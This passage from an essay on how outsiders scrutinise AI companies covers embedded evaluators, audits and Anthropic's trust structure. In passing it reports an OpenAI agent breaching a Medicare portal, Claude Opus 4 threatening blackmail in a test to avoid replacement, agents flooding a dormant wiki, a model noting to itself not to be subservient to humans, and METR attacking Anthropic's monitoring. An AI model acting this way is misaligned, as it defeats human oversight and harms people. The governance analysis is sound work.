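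After OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, though, an evaluator would only have needed to read the incident records and have permission to tell someone. The case therefore supports a right to see incident records and report them to a government more strongly than it supports the hope that evaluators would have caught the agent during the breach.

### The price of getting in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised outsiders employee-like access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), describes what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

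OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had already published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those terms meet some but not all of the conditions in the letter.

| | What the letter's signatories want | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
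|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Money | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Full editorial control, with time-limited redactions to protect a few critical interests | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
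| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Direct contact with a board committee if talks with the company fail; the committee also gets the unredacted findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. If an evaluator working under Transluce's terms had discovered the breach, the company and the board committee would have heard about it, but the evaluator probably could not have told the public.

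Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, has a different restriction. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest. Even so, interviews under this rule will often give Apollo leads to investigate rather than findings it can publish.

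Companies have legitimate reasons for some of these terms. Charnock and colleagues note that people working on site are likely to come across trade secrets by accident. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that the company broke its own policy.

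A bigger problem is that evaluators need the company's permission to do their work. OpenAI approved Transluce's staff and controls its access, and the two have agreed only that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid. There is also good evidence that payment by the company under review affects results. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when their fees came from a common pool instead of the firm they were auditing. They also cite research showing that car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors when they can.

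Permanent evaluators would be harder to fool with a temporary clean-up but more likely to become friendly with the people they inspect, so staying longer might help less than it seems. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed that wards got cleaner during inspection periods, which supports Charnock and colleagues' recommendation to have evaluators there all the time. But in a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, also cited by Raji and colleagues, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Rotating the evaluators while keeping the programme going might reduce both problems, though each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

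Finally, the public cannot repeat an inside inspection. Readers of an audit report, like readers of a system card, have to trust an author who saw evidence they cannot see, although an auditor is more independent than the company. HireVue, which sells hiring software, once required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read an audit it had commissioned.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by disclosing the limits on their work. METR stated in its risk report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Readers then know roughly how much they are taking on trust, although they still can't check the findings.

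### What auditors need from published documents

An auditor needs a standard to compare a company against. Raji and colleagues describe audits as measuring performance against expected behaviour, and they warn that vague instructions produce results nobody can act on. They suggest that an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that auditing requires meaningful standards and strong incentives for companies to comply with them.

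For an AI company, many of those standards are in the documents that close readers study. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, combines the two kinds of scrutiny by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. A legally required audit depends less on the company's goodwill than a voluntary one, although the company still chooses and hires the auditor.

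The quality of such an audit depends on the wording of the published text. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by "external parties as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Such wording is hard to breach, so an auditor could confirm that either company had complied without learning much. A close reader can point out this weakness before anyone pays for the audit, and campaign for wording that a company could breach.

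Not all inspection needs a published standard, however. METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it, and did not have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise. Such open-ended searches may be the most valuable thing insiders do, because they can find problems that no framework mentions. Published standards become necessary when someone wants to claim that a company has failed to do what it should, not just that its systems are vulnerable.

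Readers can also check how much access auditors get. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce wrote in November that its access was "not comparable". Mowshowitz compared the pledge with the new terms and concluded that the programme was welcome but did not meet the commitment. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. They could all find this out from outside OpenAI because the pledge and the terms were both public.

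## The case that scrutiny of documents misleads or does harm

Knowing that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's pledge did not give Mowshowitz or any other outsider the power to change them. Some critics of transparency think this makes reading documents largely futile, while others think reading them has too much effect because it frightens companies into publishing less. The two views are hard to hold together about the same company, since a company that can ignore its critics has no reason to publish less because of them. Critics also complain that outsiders misread the documents and choose what to read with their own aims in mind.

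### Seeing without the power to act

According to *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge that lets people govern the system and hold it accountable. The paper lists ten ways this can fail. It is about algorithms, but several of its points apply equally well to corporate documents.

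One argument is that exposure often works through shame, which has little effect on an organisation that can live with it. Data brokers, for example, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood demands for openness. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. Another argument is that a very large disclosure can hide what matters, whether or not the company intends it to.

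Anthropic's 319-page system card for its model Fable 5 described a guardrail that worked silently. Fortune (2026) reported that this guardrail set off a backlash among AI researchers and users in June, and that Anthropic responded by improving its transparency. So readers found the passage despite the card's length, and the company made a change without a court or regulator forcing it to.

Those readers included people who used the product. *Transparent to whom?*, another paper on algorithms, argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. Fable 5 had such an audience, but a clause about models that a company uses only in-house affects no customers directly, so fewer people are likely to complain about it.

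Close readers can accept most of this objection, because they claim only to produce a record that people with power can use. The objection is right if companies change course only when a regulator, a court or paying customers take up a finding, but too strong if they regularly correct themselves in response to critics who have only the text. Fable 5 doesn't settle this, because some of the critics were customers as well as readers.

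### Penalising the companies that publish

Suppose two companies each break one in ten of their published promises, but one has published 100 and the other 20. A critic who reads everything will find ten broken promises at the first and two at the second, so the more open company looks five times worse. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less and write more vaguely.

Anthropic got a good deal of abuse for publishing its test results on Claude Opus 4, and Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies might disclose less to avoid the same treatment. In one test from Anthropic's 120-page report, the model worked for a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. It frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. Goldman also pointed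 to Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card, but the backlash can't have caused either, because they happened in March and April and the backlash came in May.

The fullest version of the argument from inside a company comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic. Many people had understood early versions of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a promise to pause development if the company could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, moved away from such a commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post expressing personal views, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change and complained that many people saw any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. If Karnofsky had expected this reaction, they would have wanted the first version to be "far less ambitious".

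Karnofsky also thought that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. The policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the reasons for the revision, and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. The pressure came partly from the promise itself, but it would presumably have been much weaker if nobody had been checking whether Anthropic kept it.

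The new policy requires Anthropic to publish risk reports but does little to ensure that they are good, and Karnofsky hoped that outsiders would compare different companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks instead how far Anthropic broke its promises. That is a fair question even about a sensible revision, because people may have relied on the old version.

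Some evidence suggests that scrutiny makes companies guarded. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied reports that 24 organisations had submitted under a voluntary scheme backed by the G7 governments. They suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may "paradoxically provide less granular information" than they could, and refer readers to their own curated documents. However, large AI developers also have more competitors to worry about and more existing documents to link to, so it is hard to know how much of this is due to scrutiny.

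OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence on the other side. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, where OpenAI's agents had been writing messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports.

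Some of these were embarrassing. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that left notes 27 times during training telling itself not to be subservient to humans. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had rated two incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

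In this case, critics attacked a company for its silence, and it published more. The deterrence argument assumes that a company can safely stay quiet, which is less true when outsiders might find the evidence themselves. The framework is voluntary, though, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose cases.

Watchdogs can also remove much of the penalty for openness by marking companies down for silence. In the example of the two companies, suppose the critic checks 100 topics and counts a failure wherever a company has broken its promise or made none. The open company would then have 10 failures and the quiet one 82. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no credit for silence, and vague answers can lose credit too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, faults OpenAI for having "unclearly stated" how it acquired its data.

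The law can also set a minimum. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued in 2025 for legal requirements covering safety frameworks and system cards, and SB 53 has since imposed one for frameworks. But developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a new reason to avoid precise promises. The law may therefore make companies publish frameworks while encouraging them to write vaguer ones.

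A good test of the deterrence argument would compare how companies' documents changed after heavy criticism with how documents changed at companies that were not heavily criticised. If only the criticised companies became vaguer or published less, the argument would be well supported. The general decline in openness that Stanford HAI reported in December 2025 is not enough to establish it, because growing competition could also explain the decline.

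### Missing context and legitimate secrets

Companies often say that their critics have misunderstood a document, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53. Sometimes critics clearly have. In a 2023 critique published by EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors reviewed the first transparency index's assessment of BLOOM-Z, an openly released language model. BLOOM-Z had lost marks for not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although a paper linked from the start of its documentation gave that information. Details of the training data and restrictions in the licence were also missed. Lambert and his colleagues put the corrected score at 85%.

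The critics disclosed that they had a stake in the result, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Their first version overlooked a point that the index awards for full access to a model, and they later added a correction. Evidently insiders can misread documents too, and both sides' errors came to light because the documents and scores were public.

More context does not always end a dispute. Under Karnofsky's post, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company, and quoted an old comment by one of them, Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replied that his comment was about whether the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause, which he said it did, and not about whether Anthropic might change the policy. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then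 changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Both knew that the policy allowed revisions. They disagreed about what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it, and inside knowledge does not help much to settle that question.

The same commenter believed the policy required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. They had told Anthropic employees that the company could not realistically do this and would have to change the policy. By the commenter's account, most of the employees dismissed this. Karnofsky later wrote in his post that there was no plausible way to reach that level of protection in the time available without a pause or something similarly drastic. The commenter, an outsider who described their background in computer security as amateur, seems to have judged the promise better than many people inside the company.

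Secrecy is a harder problem because some reasons for it are good. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined bills in four states, including the one that became SB 53. All four let developers redact information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Hattingh thought such exemptions were appropriate but that the one for trade secrets was too broad.

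Information can count as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Suppose a developer invents a much more efficient safety test that a rival could copy after learning the basic idea. The developer would have a legitimate reason to redact the whole procedure, and the public could not then judge whether the test was any good. A developer could also redact something embarrassing by claiming it might be a trade secret, and the draft bills had no procedure for challenging this.

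Hattingh proposed requiring companies to disclose trade secrets when the public needs them to understand catastrophic risks, and letting attorneys general contest redactions. Waiting to adopt these rules could make them harder to impose. In 2002 a US appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. It found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because the law had traditionally let companies keep their ingredients secret. AI companies could one day make a similar argument.

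Confidentiality also makes it hard for a company to defend itself. Karnofsky worried that an outside reviewer with access to private information might criticise Anthropic unfairly, and that it would be "hard to argue in public about sensitive private details". A company has much the same problem when a reader of its public documents draws a wrong conclusion that only private information could correct.

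Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests a partial solution, which is to have a reviewer read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they remove key evidence of risk. If reviewers usually found that the missing material reversed the critics' conclusions, outsiders would have to be much more cautious. If it usually changed only a detail, or the company had no good reason to withhold it, the argument that critics lack context would be much weaker. Published corrections are a rougher test of the same thing. The corrections that an Anthropic employee sent to AI Lab Watch raised the company's score by three points, while the corrections for BLOOM-Z were far more serious.

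### Choosing what to look at

A watchdog can quote every document accurately and still mislead people through its choice of companies and questions. Lambert and colleagues made this complaint about the transparency index. They thought it measured whether a company was a good service provider, and that its many questions about terms of service and user data made little sense for a research project. Only three of its 100 points depended directly on releasing a model's weights or training data, which they considered the most fundamental kinds of openness.

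The index gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 48%. Lambert and colleagues said that an index designed for researchers would have given it zero, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model. Both scores could rest on a correct reading of the documents, since the two indexes serve people who want different things. Lambert and colleagues also called the existing index largely a "pay-to-win game", in which a rich company could raise its score by hiring staff to write about each item on the list.

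Companies have questioned critics' motives, and OpenAI used a subpoena to ask who was funding the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Readers can check the group's quotations whatever its motives. That protects them against invented evidence but not against selective scrutiny, because a reader who confirms ten criticisms of one company still learns nothing about a rival that the group never examined.

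Reviewers' aims and loyalties can also make them too lenient. Karnofsky noted that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

One could test how much these loyalties matter by giving the same documents and criteria to people with different aims, such as a campaigner, a company lawyer and an academic. If they reached similar scores, their motives would not be affecting how they read, though the choice of criteria could still favour one side. To test for bias in the choice of targets, someone would have to apply a watchdog's criteria to the companies it had left out. Lambert and colleagues made the first check easier by publishing their rescoring of BLOOM-Z as a spreadsheet, so anyone who suspects them of favouring their own model can go through it point by point.

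## Can outsiders tell who controls a company? Anthropic's trust, 2023 to 2026

For three years, outsiders tried to work out from incomplete documents how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. Anthropic disclosed many of the trust's terms when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so readers can now check those outsiders' conclusions.

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so whoever elects most of the board has a lot of control over the company. Anthropic had promised the trust the power to elect a majority of its board. Outside readers mostly wanted to know whether anyone else could take that power away.

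### What Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023

Anthropic gave the trust its power in 2023 by creating a new class of shares, Class T, which only the trust holds. The shares have little or no financial value, but they carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained that this right would first cover one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. All three writers are lawyers who had helped Anthropic design the trust, so they knew the private documents well but were not independent.

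Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it may refuse for reasons such as customer confidentiality. They also get advance notice of some major actions. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and concern themselves more with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

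Both accounts also described how a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. A change would normally need the consent of the trustees and of either the stockholders or, in the early years, the directors. Morley and colleagues called the supermajority provision "a kind of failsafe" and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time. Neither account gave a percentage.

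### Stein-Perlman's suspicion

In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, and a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to do so. Even without a vote, the threat of one could stop the trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman also inferred, as described earlier, that Anthropic was probably withholding the details because they were weak.

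Stein-Perlman's complaint was about secrecy. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement or, failing that, let an auditor read it and give an opinion. Stein-Perlman did not think the trust should necessarily have as much power as possible, and accepted that another group might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

Two more things looked suspicious. Morley and colleagues had written that the company, and stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough, could "enforce" the trust, which sounded like another way to control it. The trust was also due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

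### The voting rule in the certificate

The certificate of incorporation that Stein-Perlman ordered from Delaware in June 2024 contained the missing percentages. Stockholders could amend the parts of the certificate that protect the trust in either of two ways, both of which became harder one year after the "Final Phase-In Date".

| | Before the one-year anniversary | From the anniversary on |
|---|---|---|
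| **Route 1: all three groups must approve** | | |
| Voting common stock held by the founders | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | A majority | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| **Route 2: all general votes counted together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Both routes exclude non-voting preferred stock and the trust's Class T shares. The Series A requirement changed from more than half to at least half, which makes it very slightly easier to meet.

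Anthropic had written that changes would require "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders. In the AI Lab Watch post about the certificate, Stein-Perlman wrote that this description was odd and misleading if it referred to these thresholds. The criticism seems fair for the earlier period, when route 1 needed only simple majorities.

The certificate defined the Final Phase-In Date as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and the day eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Because the eight months ran from the board's determination, readers could not work out the date by adding up investments reported in the news. Stein-Perlman put it in November 2024, which implies that the board made its determination around March of that year. In November 2024 the trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors, and the stricter voting rule began a year later,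 in November 2025. Without the board's determination, the stricter rule would not have begun until May 2028.

### How a minority could change the trust

An invented example shows how the two routes differ. Suppose Anthropic's stockholders had 1,000 votes in all:

- The founders had 300.
- Series A investors had 100.
- Other preferred investors had 400.
- Employees and other holders of common stock had 200.

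Under the earlier rule, route 1 needed 151 founder votes, 51 Series A votes and 201 other preferred votes, or 403 in total. Holders of about 40% of the votes could therefore have changed the trust even if everyone else objected. The later rule raises the total to 575 (225, 50 and 300).

Route 2 needs 850 votes under the later rule, so any bloc with more than 15% of the votes can block it. The employees and other common stockholders, with 20%, could do so on their own, but they could not block route 1, which does not count their votes. Series A investors with only 51 votes, about 5% of the total, could block route 1 but not route 2. An investor with 151 of the other preferred votes could block both.

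The percentages alone could not tell Stein-Perlman how secure the trust was, because that depended on who held each kind of stock.

Neither 2023 account had mentioned that the certificate also required at least 75% of the board, in addition to the stockholders, to approve a change to these provisions. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of the trust's choices would have to agree. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in the post that this would protect the trust well against amendments to the certificate, but not necessarily against whatever the private trust agreement allowed. Stein-Perlman had found no major problem in the certificate and considered that slightly good news, but warned that someone without legal training would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

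### What Stein-Perlman took back

Stein-Perlman later revised several of these worries, mostly in Anthropic's favour. An independent person explained that the right to "enforce" the trust was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules. Stein-Perlman was pleased but had not verified this. The explanation is credible because most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave, but this one exists for a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries, so somebody else needs the right to sue. In a footnote to their 2023 article, Morley and colleagues had cited the Delaware statute that permits this.

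Stein-Perlman also tried to work out how many votes each investor held, but gave up. Some shares from the same funding round had votes and others did not, and public information did not show which investors held which kind. Stein-Perlman still learned enough to conclude, tentatively, that the thresholds were very reasonable. The fear about Amazon and Google proved wrong when it later became public that neither held voting shares.

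These corrections weakened the inference from Anthropic's silence but did not refute it. Anthropic may have kept the percentages private because they were embarrassing, and the simple majorities in force in 2024 are a plausible reason for embarrassment. Lawyers' ordinary caution would also explain the silence, and nothing in the certificate favours either explanation.

### The 61% clause

In late 2025 another reader, Drake Thomas, paid Delaware $60 for the March 2025 version of the certificate and uploaded it. Thomas confirmed that the stricter thresholds now applied and noticed a clause absent from the 2023 version. Under that clause, the board might need approval for certain matters from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors then serving.

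The number matters because three directors out of five make 60%. The trust could elect a majority of the board, and those directors would still fall one vote short on whatever matters the clause covered. The investors' rights agreement listed those matters, but it was private. Thomas thought they might include dismissing the chief executive, and so moderately lowered an estimate of the trust's power.

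Stein-Perlman, who had collected nearly all the earlier versions, replied that they had not compared them carefully and had not known about the clause. A second reader did catch it, but by then it could have been in force for up to two years. As far as Stein-Perlman knew, no lawyer independent of Anthropic had read the certificate.

### When the trust really had a majority

The trust gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors were a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that the majority was short-lived. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

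If the board splits evenly, the certificate gives the chief executive an extra vote, unless they have a conflict of interest. So for at least four and a half months after Kreps left, Dario Amodei could have broken a tie between the trust's directors and the others, though presumably not in a vote on his own dismissal. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat, but the seat was still empty in early October.

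Kingston thought Anthropic had until September 2027 to give the trust the right to elect a majority of the board. The fallback date in the certificate was May 2027, and the trust had gained that right long before then. The trust was also down to three trustees because it had not filled its vacancies, but Kingston, who noticed the number, wondered whether a supermajority of investors had reduced the trust's size. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that the trust still had five seats, four of them filled.

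Outsiders even had to infer which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic's announcement that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, was joining the board did not mention the trust. Kingston first guessed that the trust had appointed Liddell, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as the trust's appointee. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, concluded by elimination that the trust had appointed Liddell. The board had seven seats, common stockholders had elected both Amodeis, and preferred stockholders had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi.

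### A last reading before the filing

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, and loops described the new version on 7 October. It no longer contained the 61% clause, but loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave some powers to the director elected by preferred stockholders.

More surprisingly, loops found no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed. Since Anthropic had always described an override, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

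This conflicts with the usual reading of the 2024 certificate. In a footnote to the AI Lab Watch post, Stein-Perlman had already described a clause that seemed to make Class T stock permanent unless the trust gave it up, and another that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the stock existed. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. Anthropic may have removed the stockholder route in September 2026, or loops may have given more weight to clauses that were already there. Comparing the two versions of the certificate line by line should show which.

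In the lawyers' 2023 article, Morley and colleagues had also written that the trust agreement, the certificate and the other key contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for major amendments. That supports loops's view that the trust agreement contained an override. It also suggests that the percentages Stein-Perlman found in 2024 applied to the trust agreement, at least at first.

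Newspapers had no better information. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. It also credited the trust with the power to block important decisions, but both the 2023 descriptions and the certificate gave the trust only advance notice of them, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust would then have to act through the directors it had chosen.

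### The new structure in the S-1

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October. It set out five classes of common stock, two of which consist of a single share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
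| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake. The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders decide the other three, so public investors cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes. Popular AI (2026) warned in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's and founders' powers cannot be added into a single percentage, because the founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

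Anthropic described the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That wording allows for what happened in May. Four of seven authorized seats are a majority, but if one of the four is empty, the trust's directors are only half of the six people serving.

The seven founders hold 50.1% of the voting power in Anthropic but, on Lichtenberg's figures, own only about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. The founders can give away most of their shares and still keep the 50.1%, until their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

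According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how to cast the founders' vote. If a majority cannot agree, the vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so ordinary stockholders would decide the outcome. Wise also noted that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven. Readers of the 2024 certificate had to guess who counted as a "Founder" under the private voting agreement, though that definition need not match the new list.

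The founders' voting share became public through leaks; none of the close readers had found it in a document. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* relied on two people familiar with the matter and noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed the exact percentage and the plan for an employee class. loops, who knew of these reports, correctly predicted that Anthropic would amend its certificate again for the share sale. Readers could not have found the new terms in the certificate before Anthropic adopted them, however carefully they read it.

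### Who can overrule the trust now

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties. Both can be true if changing the trust is one of the limited matters on which employees vote. Popular AI similarly described the employees' class as voting on specified protections.

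If Mowshowitz is right, control of the override has passed from investors to the founders and their staff. In 2023 the lawyers presented the override as a safeguard for stockholders, and Stein-Perlman feared that investors would use it to put profit first. The founders and staff may care more about Anthropic's mission than an outside investor would, but they also run the company that the trust is supposed to check.

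Neither description gives a percentage, so readers cannot tell from them how hard an override would be or whether it would need board approval. The old route 1 almost certainly changed, because it counted the votes of Series A and other preferred stock, and the new structure has only common stock. The 85% rule could have survived. If it did, and the founders' share counted towards it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of the Class A vote. This calculation is only an illustration, and Mowshowitz's account points to a different rule based on employees.

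The precise terms should be in the new certificate and in the trust agreement, which Rijo found among the filing's exhibits.

The filing also covers what happens if the trust loses its power. Class T stock has no expiry date, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic had planned for the stock's disappearance to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

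### Formal power and its use

Even the complete documents would not fully settle who controls Anthropic. Popular AI noted that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence depends mainly on which directors it picks and what they then do. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. Stokel-Walker added that the prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

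The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research group. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Thomas had also worried more about the trustees' knowledge of AI safety than about their legal powers. The trustees' names and careers are public, but only a serious disagreement with management would show how they use their position.

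### Marking the inferences

The readers usually interpreted clauses correctly, but they did worse when they had to guess at something outside the text, such as who held the votes or why a seat was empty. Several of their correct readings soon became outdated because Anthropic changed the terms.

| Inference | Document behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent | The 2023 descriptions | Confirmed by the 2024 certificate, which also required 75% of the board; since overtaken by the new share structure |
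| The required majorities might be low | The lack of percentages in the 2023 descriptions | Partly confirmed: simple majorities of three groups were enough until November 2025 |
| Anthropic was withholding the terms because they were weak | Its failure to publish the trust agreement | Still unknown |
| Amazon and Google might have the votes to override the trust | Their large investments | Corrected: they hold non-voting stock |
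| Stockholders could use their right to "enforce" the trust to control it | The lawyers' 2023 article | Probably corrected: the right seems to apply only if the trust breaks its rules |
| Three trust-elected directors could not act alone on some matters | The March 2025 certificate | Overtaken: the clause had gone by October 2026 |
| Investors might have reduced the size of the trust | The list of trustees in mid-2026 | Corrected: it still had five seats |
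| The trust appointed Liddell | The allocation of board seats in the September 2026 certificate | Likely, because the other seats are accounted for |
| The power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement | The September 2026 certificate | Still unknown for that version; the S-1 has since changed the structure |
| Anthropic would amend its certificate again for the share sale | Press reports of the founders' new votes | Confirmed by the S-1 |
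| The founders and employees can together overrule the trust | The S-1, as Mowshowitz read it | Consistent with the new share classes, but the required majorities are still unknown |

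## What did outsiders miss about OpenAI? Public records compared with court evidence

Readers could check their guesses about Anthropic's trust once the company had filed to sell shares, and a lawsuit gave OpenAI's critics a similar chance. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, took the company and its leaders to trial in spring 2026, where the leaders had to answer questions under oath. By then outsiders understood fairly well how OpenAI's legal duties were changing, but they knew much less about what its leaders owned.

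### A word missing from the tax return

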